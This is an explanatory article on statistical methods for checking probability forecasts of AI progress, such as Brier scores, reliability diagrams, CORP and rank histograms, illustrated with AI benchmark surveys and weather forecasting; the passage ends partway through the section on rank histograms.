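# Verifying probabilistic forecasts of AI capabilities against past forecast records

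## What does it mean to check a probability forecast?

A probability forecast gives the probability of an event, or of each possible value of a quantity, before anyone knows the outcome. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) publish many of these forecasts, including the chance that a company will rate its next model as dangerous, the score that the best system will reach on a test, and the year in which AI will take over a kind of work. Checking forecasts, which meteorologists call verification, means comparing them with what happened. The comparison uses a forecast record, which is an archive of forecasts paired with their outcomes.

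A single outcome is usually weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was sound. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been sound, since it implied a 30% chance of that outcome. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Testing a 70% forecast requires collecting many events to which the forecaster gave about a 70% chance and checking whether about 70% of them happened. This tests how the forecaster assigns probabilities in general, because nobody can observe the "true" probability of a single event.

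A handful of outcomes is also weak evidence of whether forecasts were well calibrated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast the year's developments. Some questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels went up. If the three probabilities were right and the events were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time (0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30), which is too often to conclude that the forecasts were too low. The events were probably linked as well, since better models can raise several risk levels at once, and that would make all three happening together more likely than 12%.

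### The forms a forecast takes

Respondents to the OpenAI questions gave the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest form of probability forecast. Such a forecast enters the record only when its question has resolved, meaning that someone has settled the outcome under the question's stated rules. The median respondent gave 40% on the same survey's persuasion question, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework during the year, and the question never resolved.

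Other forecasts concern a number, often a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and over time. FrontierMath, for example, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The survey's median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. A median is only one point of a forecast. To convey uncertainty, a forecaster can give an interval, such as an 80% chance of a score between 25% and 60%, or a full distribution. On Metaculus, a platform that pools the predictions of thousands of users, forecasters draw a probability curve over a range of values and, on newer questions, can add a probability that the result will fall outside that range.

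A forecast's lead time is the time between making it and its outcome, and the same question can be forecast at several lead times. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an expert panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. If the 2026 forecast proved accurate, that would not show that the 2030 forecast deserves trust.

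Many AI forecasts use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the task's length. It then runs the model on the tasks, fits a logistic curve to its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%). A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. For example, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three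 hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, leading models had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not support reliable measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since updated the measurements with far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast of a time horizon therefore has to specify a set of tasks, or the outcome will depend on which set METR is using. Tenfold gains in time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,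 reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A forecast of an arrival date spreads probability over the years in which a milestone might come. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all expected it to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress by much (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A usable record has to keep both forecasts with their dates. It also has to keep the condition, because the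 November forecast could not be tested after such a slowdown.

The last form is a set of simulated futures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a model that computes when AI will automate coding. It originally relied on METR's time horizons, and they have since worked on two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. Running such a model a thousand times, with the uncertain inputs drawn afresh each time, gives a thousand arrival dates. A set of values like this, meant as equally likely draws from one forecast distribution, is called an ensemble.

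Any of these forms can produce yes-or-no forecasts. A distribution over benchmark scores gives a probability that the score will be 50% or lower. If 300 of 1,000 simulated futures have automated coding before 2028, the ensemble gives that event a 30% chance. Most of the theory can therefore be explained with yes-or-no forecasts, the simplest case.

### Reliability and discrimination

Reliability, which many authors call calibration, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The exact definition in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) requires that, for every probability p the forecaster uses, the event happens in 100 × p percent of the cases with that forecast. Discrimination is how much outcomes differ between cases given different probabilities.

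A forecaster can be reliable without separating likely events from unlikely ones. Take 100 yes-or-no questions about AI, of which 40 turn out "yes". Forecaster A knows this overall share, the base rate, and says 40% every time. Forecaster B says 60% for 50 of the questions, of which 30 turn out "yes", and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 do. Both are perfectly reliable. But A's forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for, while the events B called more likely happened three times as often as the others.

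In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) discussed rain forecasts at the U.S. Weather Bureau and warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. The most useful probabilities are generally close to 0 or 1. When a forecast is a full distribution, the equivalent quality is sharpness, meaning a narrow spread. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining reliable.

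### The Brier score

The usual way to grade yes-or-no forecasts is the score that Brier proposed in that paper. The Brier score is the mean of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. The three OpenAI forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are again too few for this to mean much.

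Brier worried about forecasters who play the system. If the grading method favours some answer other than the one they believe, they will learn to give that answer. A score is proper when a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating their true belief, and strictly proper when every other answer does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a line of algebra shows why. Someone who believes that an event has probability q, and states p, expects a score of

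q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and a worse score of 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the score were the plain distance between p and o, without the square, the expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would exaggerate.

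The second term, q(1 − q), is the expected score of even a perfectly reliable forecaster. It peaks at 0.25 for events with a 50% chance. Metaculus staff said of their own AI questions that hard questions produce poor scores however well the forecaster judges them. Comparing two forecasters by their Brier scores is therefore fair only if both answered the same questions, or at least equally hard ones.

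Even on the same questions, one number can hide what went wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the penalty for poor reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For the 100 questions above, it is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Another forecaster, C, sorts the questions the same way as B but sets every probability 20 points too high.

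| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 60% and 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C | 80% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A and C tie, but a reader who knew of C's bias could subtract 20 points from each of C's forecasts and get B's record. No adjustment would make A's forecasts informative. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the pattern of errors, which a reliability diagram shows for yes-or-no forecasts and a rank histogram shows for ensembles.

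The choice of score also matters, because two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even though forecasters can expect their best score under either by reporting the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it becomes infinite if something happens that the forecaster had called impossible. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example from solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193 (lower is better), but the agency's logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587.

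### Scoring a forecast of a number

For benchmark scores and dates the counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, and let y be the actual result. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for values of x below the result and 1 from the result upwards. That step is the curve that someone who knew the result in advance would have drawn. At each x the squared gap is the Brier score for the question "will the result be x or less?", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain. The CRPS is strictly proper as well. It comes in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it is just the distance from the result, a convenience that *Easy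 Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) gives as one reason for its popularity. The survey's 40% for FrontierMath, taken as a single value, scores 0.7 percentage points.

A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one if the result is close to its centre, but worse if the result is far away. Suppose two forecasters both centre their forecasts on the survey's medians, but one spreads the probability evenly over 20 points and the other over 60. On FrontierMath, where the median was nearly right, the narrow forecast scores better, with 1.7 points against 5.0. On Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity competition tasks, the median was 62% and the result was 82%. That result is outside the narrow forecast's range, so the narrow forecast scores worse, with 16.7 against 11.7. Which width is better in general depends on how often medians miss by that much, and two benchmarks are too few to tell.

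### From weather to AI

Most of these methods developed in weather forecasting. Brier's colleagues at the Weather Bureau tried out his score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, and Waghmare and Ziegel call the CRPS the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities. A weather service forecasts the same kinds of event every day and soon learns what happened. AI forecasters have few outcomes to learn from and often wait years for them, and the measures used in their questions change in the meantime. One unexpectedly strong model can also decide many of those questions in the same direction.

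## How does a reliability diagram test yes-or-no forecasts?

A reliability diagram is a plot of how often events happened against the probability that a forecaster gave them. Suppose that someone has answered 50 yes-or-no questions using only three probabilities, and that all 50 have resolved:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 15% |
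| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

A reliability diagram shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The three groups become three points, at (10%, 15%), (50%, 60%) and (90%, 80%). The diagonal marks where the two percentages are equal. With unlimited questions, all of a perfectly reliable forecaster's points would lie on it. The stated probability was too low for points above the diagonal and too high for points below it. Here the forecaster was 5 percentage points too low at 10%, 10 too low at 50%, and 10 too high at 90%.

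This comparison fully captures reliability for yes-or-no outcomes. Gneiting and Resin (2022) explain in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that forecasts of such outcomes have one universal standard of reliability, while forecasts of a number can meet one standard and fail another.

The points don't show how many forecasts each one represents, so the diagram usually comes with a bar chart of the number of forecasts at each probability. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, describes its version, the sharpness diagram, in *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*. The bar chart also helps readers judge discrimination. Forecasters A and B from the previous section both have all their points on the diagonal, so only the spread of their forecasts, which the bar chart shows, distinguishes B from A.

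### Overconfidence, underconfidence and bias

An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0% and 100%. Events given a 10% chance happen more often than that, and events given a 90% chance happen less often, so the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. A line through them is flatter than the diagonal. An underconfident forecaster stays too close to the middle, which makes the line steeper than the diagonal, with a slope above 1. MacRae and Christensen show that a known puzzle in seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that shapes European winters, is equivalent to a reliability diagram with this steeper slope.

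A steady bias moves all the points to the same side of the diagonal. Forecaster C, who set every probability 20 percentage points too high, has both points below it. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this kind of overprediction in two of the solar flare forecasts they compared, from Trinity College Dublin and Belgium's Royal Observatory.

The Met Office suggests using such patterns to make approximate corrections to its forecasts. A reader of the 50 invented forecasts might likewise treat the next "90%" as 80%. But that correction would be based on ten questions, and one more "yes" among them would have put the point on the diagonal.

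When the probabilities come from an ensemble, a flat line can also result from running the model too few times, even if the model is reliable. Suppose a simulation model is right to give every event a 50% chance, but its users run it only ten times per event. In about 17% of cases, seven or more of the ten runs will contain the event by luck. The diagram plots those cases at 70% or higher, although only half of the events happen. The reverse happens at the low end, so the model looks overconfident. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) derives the slope to expect from a reliable ensemble of a given size. It tests this on ten-member temperature forecasts four weeks ahead, and the results support the view that most of the departure from the diagonal came from the small ensemble. The effect shrinks as runs are added and is negligible with a thousand.

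### Murphy's decomposition

The split of the Brier score into three parts goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose version of 1973 uses the same quantities as the diagram. Let p<sub>j</sub> be one of the stated probabilities, n<sub>j</sub> the number of forecasts at that probability, and f<sub>j</sub> the share of those events that happened. Let n be the number of forecasts in total and f the share of all events that happened. Then

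Brier score = (1/n) Σ n<sub>j</sub>(f<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>)² − (1/n) Σ n<sub>j</sub>(f<sub>j</sub> − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term, reliability, is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert describe it as the degree to which people can take the probabilities at face value. The second term, discrimination, measures how far the observed frequencies lie from the overall frequency. The third is uncertainty, as in the previous section.

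In the example, 23 of the 50 events happened, so f is 0.46.

- Reliability term: (20 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.10² + 10 × 0.10²) / 50 = 0.007
- Discrimination term: (20 × 0.31² + 20 × 0.14² + 10 × 0.34²) / 50 = 0.0694
- Uncertainty: 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484

The Brier score is therefore 0.007 − 0.0694 + 0.2484 = 0.186. Someone who said 46% every time would have scored 0.2484. The forecaster did better because outcomes differed greatly between the three groups, and lost little of that advantage through poor reliability. Replacing each of the three probabilities, in hindsight, with the frequency observed in its group would have improved the score only to 0.179.

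### How the choice of bins changes the picture

Real forecasters usually use more than three probabilities. If someone forecasts 37% only once, the observed frequency at 37% must be either 0% or 100%. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that when every forecast is different, the reliability term equals the entire Brier score and the discrimination term equals the uncertainty, so the decomposition adds no information beyond the Brier score itself.

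The traditional remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the average forecast in each bin against the observed frequency. Narrow bins contain fewer forecasts, so their points vary more by chance, while wide bins give steadier points but group forecasts that may have different faults. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends tuning the number of bins to each problem and warns that a diagram can mislead when some bins are nearly empty.

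The 50 forecasts show how much can depend on a trivial choice. Suppose there are only two bins, with the border at 50%. The 20 forecasts of exactly 50% have to go on one side or the other:

| Where the 50% forecasts go | Lower point (forecast, observed) | Upper point (forecast, observed) | Reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bin | 30%, 37.5% | 90%, 80% | 0.0065 |
| Upper bin | 10%, 15% | 63.3%, 66.7% | 0.0017 |

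Moving the 50% forecasts to the upper bin cuts the reliability term by almost three quarters, even though the forecaster is no better. The 50% forecasts were too low and the 90% forecasts were too high, so their errors mostly cancel when they share a bin.

Binning also changes the sum of the three terms. With the 50% forecasts in the lower bin, the terms add up to 0.226, although the Brier score is 0.186. The forecaster would have scored 0.226 by saying 30% forty times and 90% ten times. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* notes that, in general, Murphy's decomposition is exact for binned forecasts but is not a controlled approximation to the score of the original ones.

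This happens with real forecasts too. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) examined 92 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. The diagrams for one forecasting method looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp upward spike caused by a bin with few forecasts. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts did not solve the problem, usually because many forecasts shared a value that fell on a border between bins.

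Researchers now often combine several binning rules. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges them into a small number with roughly equal counts. Most of its forecasts are close to zero, so equal counts alone would have produced one very wide bin at the top. The method therefore also limits each bin to a width of 10 percentage points. This limit is sensible, but another team could reasonably choose a different one and get a different diagram. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, note that binning matters less in large datasets, which doesn't help someone who has only 50 forecasts.

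### CORP: letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a method, CORP, that removes the choice. It relies on a single assumption, that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as events with lower ones. Among all curves that never go down, CORP picks the one closest to the outcomes. Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and a simple procedure called pooling adjacent violators finds the curve:

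1. Sort the forecasts by stated probability, and note the observed frequency at each distinct probability.
2. Look for neighbours in the wrong order, where the higher probability has the lower frequency.
3. Pool them, giving both the frequency of the combined group.
4. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

For example, suppose four forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The event forecast at 0.4 happened and the one at 0.6 did not, so these two outcomes are in the wrong order. Pooling them gives both a fitted value of 0.5, because one of the two events happened. The fitted values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the procedure stops because they never decrease. The pooled pair is in effect a bin, and it appears on the diagram as a flat stretch.

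In the example with 50 forecasts, the frequencies already rise, from 15% to 60% to 80%, so CORP leaves the three points unchanged. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that in such cases CORP's measures of miscalibration and discrimination equal Murphy's reliability and discrimination terms.

CORP stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible, and pooling adjacent violators. Consistent means that the curve approaches the true one as forecasts accumulate. Optimally binned means that no other bins would give better-scoring corrected forecasts without making the curve fall somewhere. Reproducible means that two people with the same data get the same diagram.

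CORP decomposes the score by comparing the original forecasts, the fitted values, and a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency. Miscalibration is how much better the fitted values score than the original forecasts, and discrimination is how much better they score than the constant forecast. For the four forecasts, the original Brier score is 0.20, the fitted values score 0.125, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. Miscalibration is therefore 0.075, discrimination is 0.125, and 0.075 − 0.125 + 0.25 equals the original 0.20. Unlike Murphy's terms with wide bins, these terms always add up to the original score, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

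The results for rain at Niamey show what the decomposition is good for. Uncertainty was 0.244 for all four methods.

| Forecasting method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's weather ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Reference forecast from climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
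| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The ensemble, from a system that Dimitriadis and colleagues describe as world-leading, did worse than a constant forecast of the overall frequency of rain because its probabilities were unreliable. Rain fell on 48% of the days when it forecast a chance between about 40% and 81%, and on 12.5% of the days when it forecast a chance between about 17% and 38%. The ensemble still discriminated between wet and dry days better than the climatology forecast, which had the better Brier score, so it contained useful information for someone who could correct its probabilities.

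CORP can hide a fault if its assumption is wrong. Suppose a forecaster's 40% events really happen more often than their 60% events, perhaps because the forecaster uses 60% mainly for a subject they misunderstand. CORP would pool the two groups and draw a flat line. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because practitioners already routinely dismiss falling curves as artefacts. Dismissing them is usually right when there are few data, but a falling curve with hundreds of forecasts in each group would deserve a closer look.

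The method also doesn't make a small record informative. The fitted curve for the four forecasts implies that events forecast at 20% never happen and events forecast at 80% always do, based on one event each. No set of four outcomes could bring the miscalibration figure to zero, because every forecast is different and each outcome is either 0 or 1. Across all 16 possible sets, a perfectly reliable forecaster would get an average miscalibration of 0.143 on these questions, about twice the 0.075 in the example. The average is this high partly because CORP fits its curve to the same outcomes that it evaluates. Loveday and colleagues consider this appropriate for diagnosing past forecasts, but point out that anyone who uses the fitted curve to correct new forecasts must test it on separate data.

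Halving the curve's typical error takes about four times as many forecasts when a forecaster uses only a few distinct probabilities, and about eight times as many when almost every forecast is different. In simulations with roughly 128 to 8,192 forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found CORP more accurate than binning in nearly every setting. The exception was when the true curve was almost flat, where using very few bins was slightly more accurate.

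### How far from the diagonal is too far?

Even a perfectly reliable forecaster will rarely get points exactly on the diagonal. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, introduced a way to show how much distance chance alone would produce. They simulate a forecaster who has made forecasts like the real ones and is perfectly reliable. The code for *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, a function in a free software package, carries this out as follows for a record of 50 forecasts:

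1. Draw 50 forecasts at random from the record, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each, simulate an outcome that is "yes" with exactly the stated probability.
3. Sort the simulated cases into the same bins as the real ones and compute the frequency in each bin.
4. Repeat this 500 times, and for each bin keep the range that holds the middle 95% of the simulated frequencies.

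These ranges, called consistency bars, are drawn as vertical lines around the diagonal. When they surround a continuous curve, as in CORP, they form a consistency band.

A confidence band instead surrounds the observed frequencies and shows which true frequencies are compatible with them. CORP simulates the outcomes for this band from the fitted curve rather than the stated probabilities, which can be badly misleading in a tiny sample. With the four forecasts, every simulated event at 20% would fail to happen and every one at 80% would happen, so the simulation would show no uncertainty about either frequency.

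With only three probabilities in use, the binomial distribution gives both kinds of range for the 50 forecasts without any simulation, if the size of each group stays fixed:

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | 95% consistency bar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0–25% | 3–38% |
| 50% | 60% | 30–70% | 36–81% |
| 90% | 80% | 70–100% | 44–97% |

All three points are inside their consistency bars, so the apparent flaws in the diagram could easily be luck. The forecaster's reliability term, 0.007, is also below the 0.0086 that a perfectly reliable forecaster would get on average with these group sizes.

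### What a diagram inside its band establishes

Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010) explain in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* that if the observed frequency is inside the bar, we cannot reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are reliable. This is much weaker than showing that they are reliable. The confidence intervals in the table show that ten outcomes are too few to tell whether the events forecast at 90% really happen 90% of the time or 50% of the time.

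Serious faults can also go undetected in small groups. Suppose the forecaster's "50%" events actually happen 65% of the time. With 20 of them, the observed frequency would still fall inside the 30–70% bar in about three out of four records. The section on data covers how many forecasts each bin needs to expose a fault of a given size.

A point outside its bar is not conclusive either, because each bar allows for chance in only one bin. With ten independent bins and 95% bars, a perfectly reliable forecaster has about a 40% chance of at least one point outside. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022) constructs a confidence band that holds for the whole curve at once. If the diagonal leaves that band anywhere, there is real evidence against reliability.

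The same paper also addresses the opposite problem, in which a traditional test on a very large dataset rejects forecasts for departures too small to matter. In an example with predictions of low birth weight, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older method that relies on bins, clearly rejected reliability even though the new band contained the entire diagonal. The paper therefore reverses the test. The starting hypothesis becomes that the forecasts are off by more than some tolerance, say 10 percentage points, and rejecting it requires the confidence band to stay within 10 points of the diagonal. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the reversed test beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

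This reversed test is the right one for someone who wants positive evidence of reliability, and the 50 forecasts fail it by a wide margin. At 50%, the confidence interval would have to fit between 40% and 60%, but it runs from 36% to 81%. A confidence band for the whole curve would be even wider.

All of these calculations treat the outcomes as independent, or at least interchangeable. Pinson and colleagues studied forecasts of numbers such as wind speed, where one hour resembles the next. When they simulated perfectly reliable forecasts over 400 time steps, some of the diagrams strayed far from the diagonal, and bars that assumed independence were too narrow. They corrected this by simulating outcomes with the same correlation over time as the real ones. They thought independence might be an acceptable assumption for yes-or-no events, because the cases with any given probability tend to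 be scattered across the record.

That argument is less convincing for AI questions, where a single new model can settle several at once. Suppose the 20 events forecast at 50% fall into four independent groups of five, and the events in each group either all happen or all fail to happen. A perfectly reliable forecaster's observed frequency can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. It falls outside the 30–70% bar 62.5% of the time, compared with about 4% if all 20 events were independent.

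## How does a rank histogram test an ensemble or a forecast range?

A rank histogram shows how often outcomes fell at each position among the sorted members of their ensembles. Suppose a simulation model gives four possible scores for the best AI system on a benchmark, 30%, 38%, 45% and 60%, and the actual result is 52%. Three of the simulated scores are below the result, so the result has rank 4 out of 5. A result below 30% would have rank 1, and a result above 60% would have rank 5.

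A single rank is almost no evidence of an ensemble's quality, because even a good ensemble produces every rank some of the time. The histogram counts how often each rank occurs across many benchmarks, each with its own four simulated scores and its own result. Only the order of the values matters, so one histogram can combine benchmark scores, company revenues and time horizons measured in minutes.

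UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, a course for weather forecasters, builds a rank histogram from temperature forecasts made three days ahead. The ten members of one ensemble range from 40°F to 54°F and divide the temperature scale into 11 bins, including one below the lowest member and one above the highest. The forecaster adds one to the count in the bin that contains the observed temperature, and repeats this for every cell in the model's grid and every forecast over several weeks.

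Anderson (1996), in *A method of producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations*, used ensemble members to divide the possible values into equally likely bins. Hamill and Colucci (1997) and Talagrand and colleagues (1997) arrived at the idea independently, according to *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020). The rank histogram is also commonly called the Talagrand diagram.

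### Why a reliable ensemble gives a flat histogram

The outcome and the ensemble members are exchangeable if swapping any of them would leave all the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the five values in order are 30, 38, 45, 52 and 60. If the simulations behave like the real world, each value is equally likely to be the actual result, so the result has a 1 in 5 chance of each rank. With K members there are K + 1 values, and the outcome has each rank with probability 1/(K + 1). *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* (Bröcker, 2008) derives this condition from the definition of reliability. Over many cases the ranks should occur about equally often, which makes the histogram flat.

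The argument works for a distribution of any shape, even one that changes from case to case. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) proves the result for members drawn independently from the true distribution of the outcome, given the data available at the time. The result holds for ensembles of any size, whereas small ensembles can tilt a reliability diagram, as *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) also points out.

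An outcome can fall outside the whole ensemble even when the ensemble is reliable. With four members, two of the five ranks lie outside the simulated range, so this should happen 40% of the time. With 1,000 members, it should happen only about 0.2% of the time. Extra members make each rank more precise, but they don't add cases. The thousand simulated arrival dates from a timelines model will yield a single rank when the milestone arrives.

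When simulated scores tie with the result, the result's rank is usually chosen at random from the possible ranks. For example, if one simulated score is below the result and two are equal to it, the rank could be 2, 3 or 4. Choosing at random keeps a reliable ensemble's histogram flat, but it can also hide faults. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), which evaluates 20-member rain forecasts, leaves out every location where the observation and all the members were dry, because a rank among 21 equal values is arbitrary. The same problem would arise with a benchmark that AI systems have nearly mastered. If the result and every simulated score are 100%, the rank is random, and many such cases would flatten the histogram of even a bad ensemble.

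### Slopes, U shapes and humps

When a histogram isn't flat, its shape suggests what is wrong. The table gives the rounded share of outcomes at each rank for four-member ensembles with different faults, assuming both the outcomes and the members are normally distributed.

| Ensemble | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
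| Half a standard deviation too low | 10% | 14% | 18% | 24% | 33% |
| Half the right spread | 31% | 13% | 11% | 13% | 31% |
| Twice the right spread | 11% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 11% |

A slope in the histogram indicates bias. If the simulated values are too low, outcomes tend to rank near the top of the ensemble, and the bars rise to the right. For benchmark scores, this would mean that AI progressed faster than simulated. For arrival dates, faster progress would make the bars rise to the left, because early arrivals have low ranks. Anyone who combines scores and dates in one histogram should first reverse the ranks of one kind, or the opposite slopes could cancel out and hide a consistent underestimate of AI progress.

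A U shape usually indicates that the ensemble has too little spread, so outcomes often fall below or above all its members. A hump indicates too much spread, so outcomes rarely reach the ensemble's edges.

The study of rain forecasts summarises the slope as a number, b = 2r/M − 1, where M is the number of members and r is the mean rank, counted from 0 to M. This number is positive when outcomes tend to be above the ensemble and negative when they tend to be below. For the biased ensemble in the table, b is about 0.28. For the other three it is zero, so b cannot be used to detect an ensemble with half the spread it should have.

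Real ensembles often have several faults at once. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, examined ten-member forecasts of temperature and wind speed at 90 US weather stations, using 1,387 cases from 19 years. Most of the histograms combined a U shape with a slope. *GenCast* (2023), on an AI weather model, uses rank histograms to judge spread but notes that this assumes the bias is fairly small. If the bias is large, most outcomes can fall beyond one end of the ensemble, where they show little about its spread.

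Chance also makes the bars uneven, especially in a small record. The section on data covers how many bins a small record can support and how dependence between outcomes affects the test.

### How a flat histogram can hide errors

Hamill's best-known warning about the tool, in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), is that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, restate his constructed example as a story in which a master forecaster gives each task to one of three students at random. The outcomes always have a standard deviation of 1. The first student's forecasts are 0.5 too high and the second's are 0.5 too low, both with the right spread. The third student's forecasts have the right centre but a standard deviation of 1.3.

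If each forecast is an ensemble of four draws from the student's distribution, the ranks come out as follows:

| Forecasts | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1, too high | 33.5% | 23.5% | 18.3% | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Student 2, too low | 10.4% | 14.3% | 18.3% | 23.5% | 33.5% |
| Student 3, too wide | 16.1% | 22.0% | 23.8% | 22.0% | 16.1% |
| All forecasts together | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

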